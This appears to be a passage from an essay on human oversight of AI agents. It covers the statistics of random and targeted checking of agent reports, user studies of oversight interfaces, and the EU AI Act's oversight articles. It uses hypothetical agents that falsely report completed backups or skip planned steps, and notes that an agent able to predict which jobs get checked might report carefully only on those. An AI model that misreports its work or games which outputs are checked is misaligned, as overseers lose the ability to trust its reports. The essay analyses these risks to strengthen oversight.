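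The evidence from ordinary speech is weaker than Stanley's examples suggest. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues surveyed people in several countries and found that raising the stakes made little difference to whether they said a character knew something. This doesn't refute Fantl and McGrath's principle, which they support with arguments as well as examples. But the traditional view is more convenient for an overseer, because a team can measure once how reliable a kind of report is, then weigh the effort of checking against the possible loss for each decision.

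### One grave error in a good record

Reliabilism judges a system by its share of correct results, regardless of how serious its errors are. Durán discusses an objection to this that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys raised in a 2020 talk about neural networks. Humphreys held that one sufficiently serious error can stop us regarding a system as reliable, even if it hardly changes the share of correct results.

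Durán illustrates the objection with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software came from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Although one failure barely lowers the software's success rate, nobody would have put the same program on the next rocket.

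Durán thinks the objection is serious, and answers it by asking what caused the error:

- A random fault may be what he calls epistemic bad luck. If the same grave error appears again when someone reruns the program in similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic. If it was a freak event, we can keep our opinion of the program.
- The conditions may have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition software. We should then suspend our trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
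- We may have relied on the wrong evidence of reliability, and should replace it with better evidence.
- Nobody may have thought of the relevant evidence. One program flagged a patient as a likely drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán leaves such cases to the people who use and study the system, who can cross-check a doubtful result and discuss what went wrong.

Durán concedes that these conditions probably won't cover every case. A reviewer pointed out that nobody can sensibly rerun a rocket launch to see whether it explodes again. Durán replies that the Ariane failure is a case of relying on the wrong evidence.

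Rerunning is also a weak test for agents, which can behave differently each time they do the same job. Suppose an agent falsely reports a completed backup in one of every ten backup jobs. After one such report, two reruns would both be correct 81% of the time (0.9²), and the overseer might mistake a systematic fault for a chance error. The overseer would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again.

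Humphreys's examples are persuasive partly because grave errors matter so much to our decisions. The cost rule already allows for this, since a larger loss makes a check worthwhile at a lower error rate, even if the system's reliability hasn't changed. But a grave error can also be evidence about reliability. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 accurate reports and then falsely reports that it has backed up a database. Its overall error rate is only 0.01%, but if just four of the earlier reports were about backups, one in five of its backup reports has been false.

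The overseer should then stop trusting the agent's reports about backups. A false report about a worthless practice database would have justified the same response, though fewer people would have noticed it. So a frequency theory can explain much of Humphreys's verdict if it counts the right cases. Durán's last example fits this explanation. An AI system suggested treating Covid-19 with an arthritis drug, which worked well but carried extra risks for patients with weak immune systems. Durán would withdraw trust in the system's suggestion only for those patients.

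### Checking at random

An overseer who accepts most reports unchecked can still check a few chosen at random. If 2% of reports are bad, the chance that n random checks include no bad report is 0.98ⁿ, so 149 checks have a just over 95% chance of including at least one. If none of the 149 is bad, the overseer can rule out a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as the zero-error rule.

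A team that accepts 20 reports a day and checks two of them will need about 75 working days to make 149 checks. In that time it will accept about 27 bad reports that nobody checked. Random checks therefore measure how often reports are bad but stop few of the bad ones. The developer still needs to examine the copied database, whether or not that day's random draw selects the report on it. The company that supplies the agent may also replace its model within those 75 days, so the team would do well to check more reports after each update.

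Overseers can catch more errors by checking reports that look suspicious than by checking at random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are bad, and an overseer picks out 50 that look odd, perhaps because they arrived too soon after the last edit. Twelve of the 50 turn out to be bad, whereas 50 random checks would have found one on average. But the overseer can't conclude that 24% of all reports are bad, or that the other 950 are fine, since eight of those are bad too. An overseer who was suspicious of the wrong features might find no bad reports among the 50 and wrongly conclude that the agent never misreports.

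A team can use both methods by checking all 50 suspicious reports and a random 100 of the other 950. If one of the 100 is bad, the team can estimate that about 9 or 10 of the 950 are. Adding the bad reports found among the 50 gives a total of about 22 in 1,000. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on one report, but it covers reports that looked fine.

The random choice of which jobs to check should come after the agent has written its report, and the agent shouldn't be able to predict it. Otherwise, an agent that can tell which jobs will be checked might report carefully only on those.

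### What people notice

These calculations assume that the person who checks a bad report will recognise that it is bad. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants ran tasks themselves and could view the agent's steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

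The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is loose. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

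For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks, half with this interface and half with the original one. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Participants who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old.

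The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old interface. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. With so few participants, the true increase in confidence could be close to zero or much larger. One possible cause is that the new interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong.

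These participants knew their job was to look for errors, had about five minutes for each task, and could search the web. If 2% of reports are bad and overseers at work also miss about half of the bad ones, a team would need to check 299 random reports, instead of 149, for a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

Better displays may help less than getting people to look at the right moment. *I'm Not Reading All of That*, a small study by Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), found that attention fell over the course of a coding task. Four software engineers, whose experience ranged from less than one year to more than ten, asked a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. They had no time limit. All four concentrated on the request and the plan, but two looked around the room while the agent worked, and a third said "I'm not reading all of that" when the results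 appeared.

In a survey immediately afterwards, none of the engineers could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. An overseer can know that the spreadsheet contains the right data without remembering the number of functions, and the engineers did look at the output. One noticed that it was inconsistent and made the agent correct it. But they couldn't have found a fault in the script this way if it didn't affect this spreadsheet. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have paid more attention to a colleague's code.

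Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked developers how they review real work. They interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025, of whom 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. All used agents at least weekly. They rarely watched an agent as it worked, and relied on four rules of thumb when reviewing the result:

- If the plan was good, the agent's work probably is too.
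- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look over the files and the summary will reveal any problems.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Some of what the developers described fits the cost rule. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read every line of code that had to work with a larger system. Checking also takes more work than it first seems. When the agent corrects one fault, it may change something else, so developers felt they had to review the whole result again.

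The rule about unfamiliar areas is harder to defend. A developer who doesn't know a programming language will find the agent's code hard to check, which is a reason to check less. But the agent's errors may be at least as common there and cause at least as much loss. If the expected loss is high, the developer should check the code anyway or find someone who can do it more easily. Trusting the plan is also risky, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often drop planned steps.

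One developer called looking for missing files a "spot check". The developer chooses what to look at instead of sampling at random, so the check can find the kinds of fault the developer expects but can't provide an estimate of how many others there are. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews record what participants said they did, but not how many errors they missed. Most participants gave agents fairly small tasks.

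### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that rejects loan applications could fall into this category, but one that repairs invoice software normally would not.

Of the four articles that matter most here, three concern the system's provider, roughly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it worked, identify risks and monitor its use. *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control.

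The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it works abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it.

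None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July. It mentions delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

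Many of the articles' requirements are procedural. A company can record every event and store the logs for six months without anyone reading them. It can also document an overseer's training and authority without showing that the overseer judged any particular output correctly.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring knowledge, since to "correctly interpret" an output is to be right about what it means. But the provider's duty is to enable overseers to do this, so a provider could meet it even if a particular overseer never interpreted an output correctly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that placing the duty about automation bias on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. It also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. One reason may be that a provider could offer in good faith, as an aid to interpretation, an interface like the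 one that made Grunde-McLaughlin's participants more confident in wrong answers.

The Act's strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before a deployer acts on it, except in police work and border control where this is disproportionate under the law. The logs must identify the people who checked, but they won't show how carefully each person looked or whether both relied on the same misleading picture.

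*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs have a similar gap in other high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. A company could narrow the gap by also recording what evidence an overseer opened before approving a result.

Article 26 requires a deployer to act when it has reason to think there is a risk, even if it isn't certain or turns out to be wrong. But a deployer whose staff accept every report unread may never have such a reason, however often the system fails. The article requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, but doesn't specify how many outputs they must examine. If the instructions included random checks, the deployer would have a much better chance of discovering failures.
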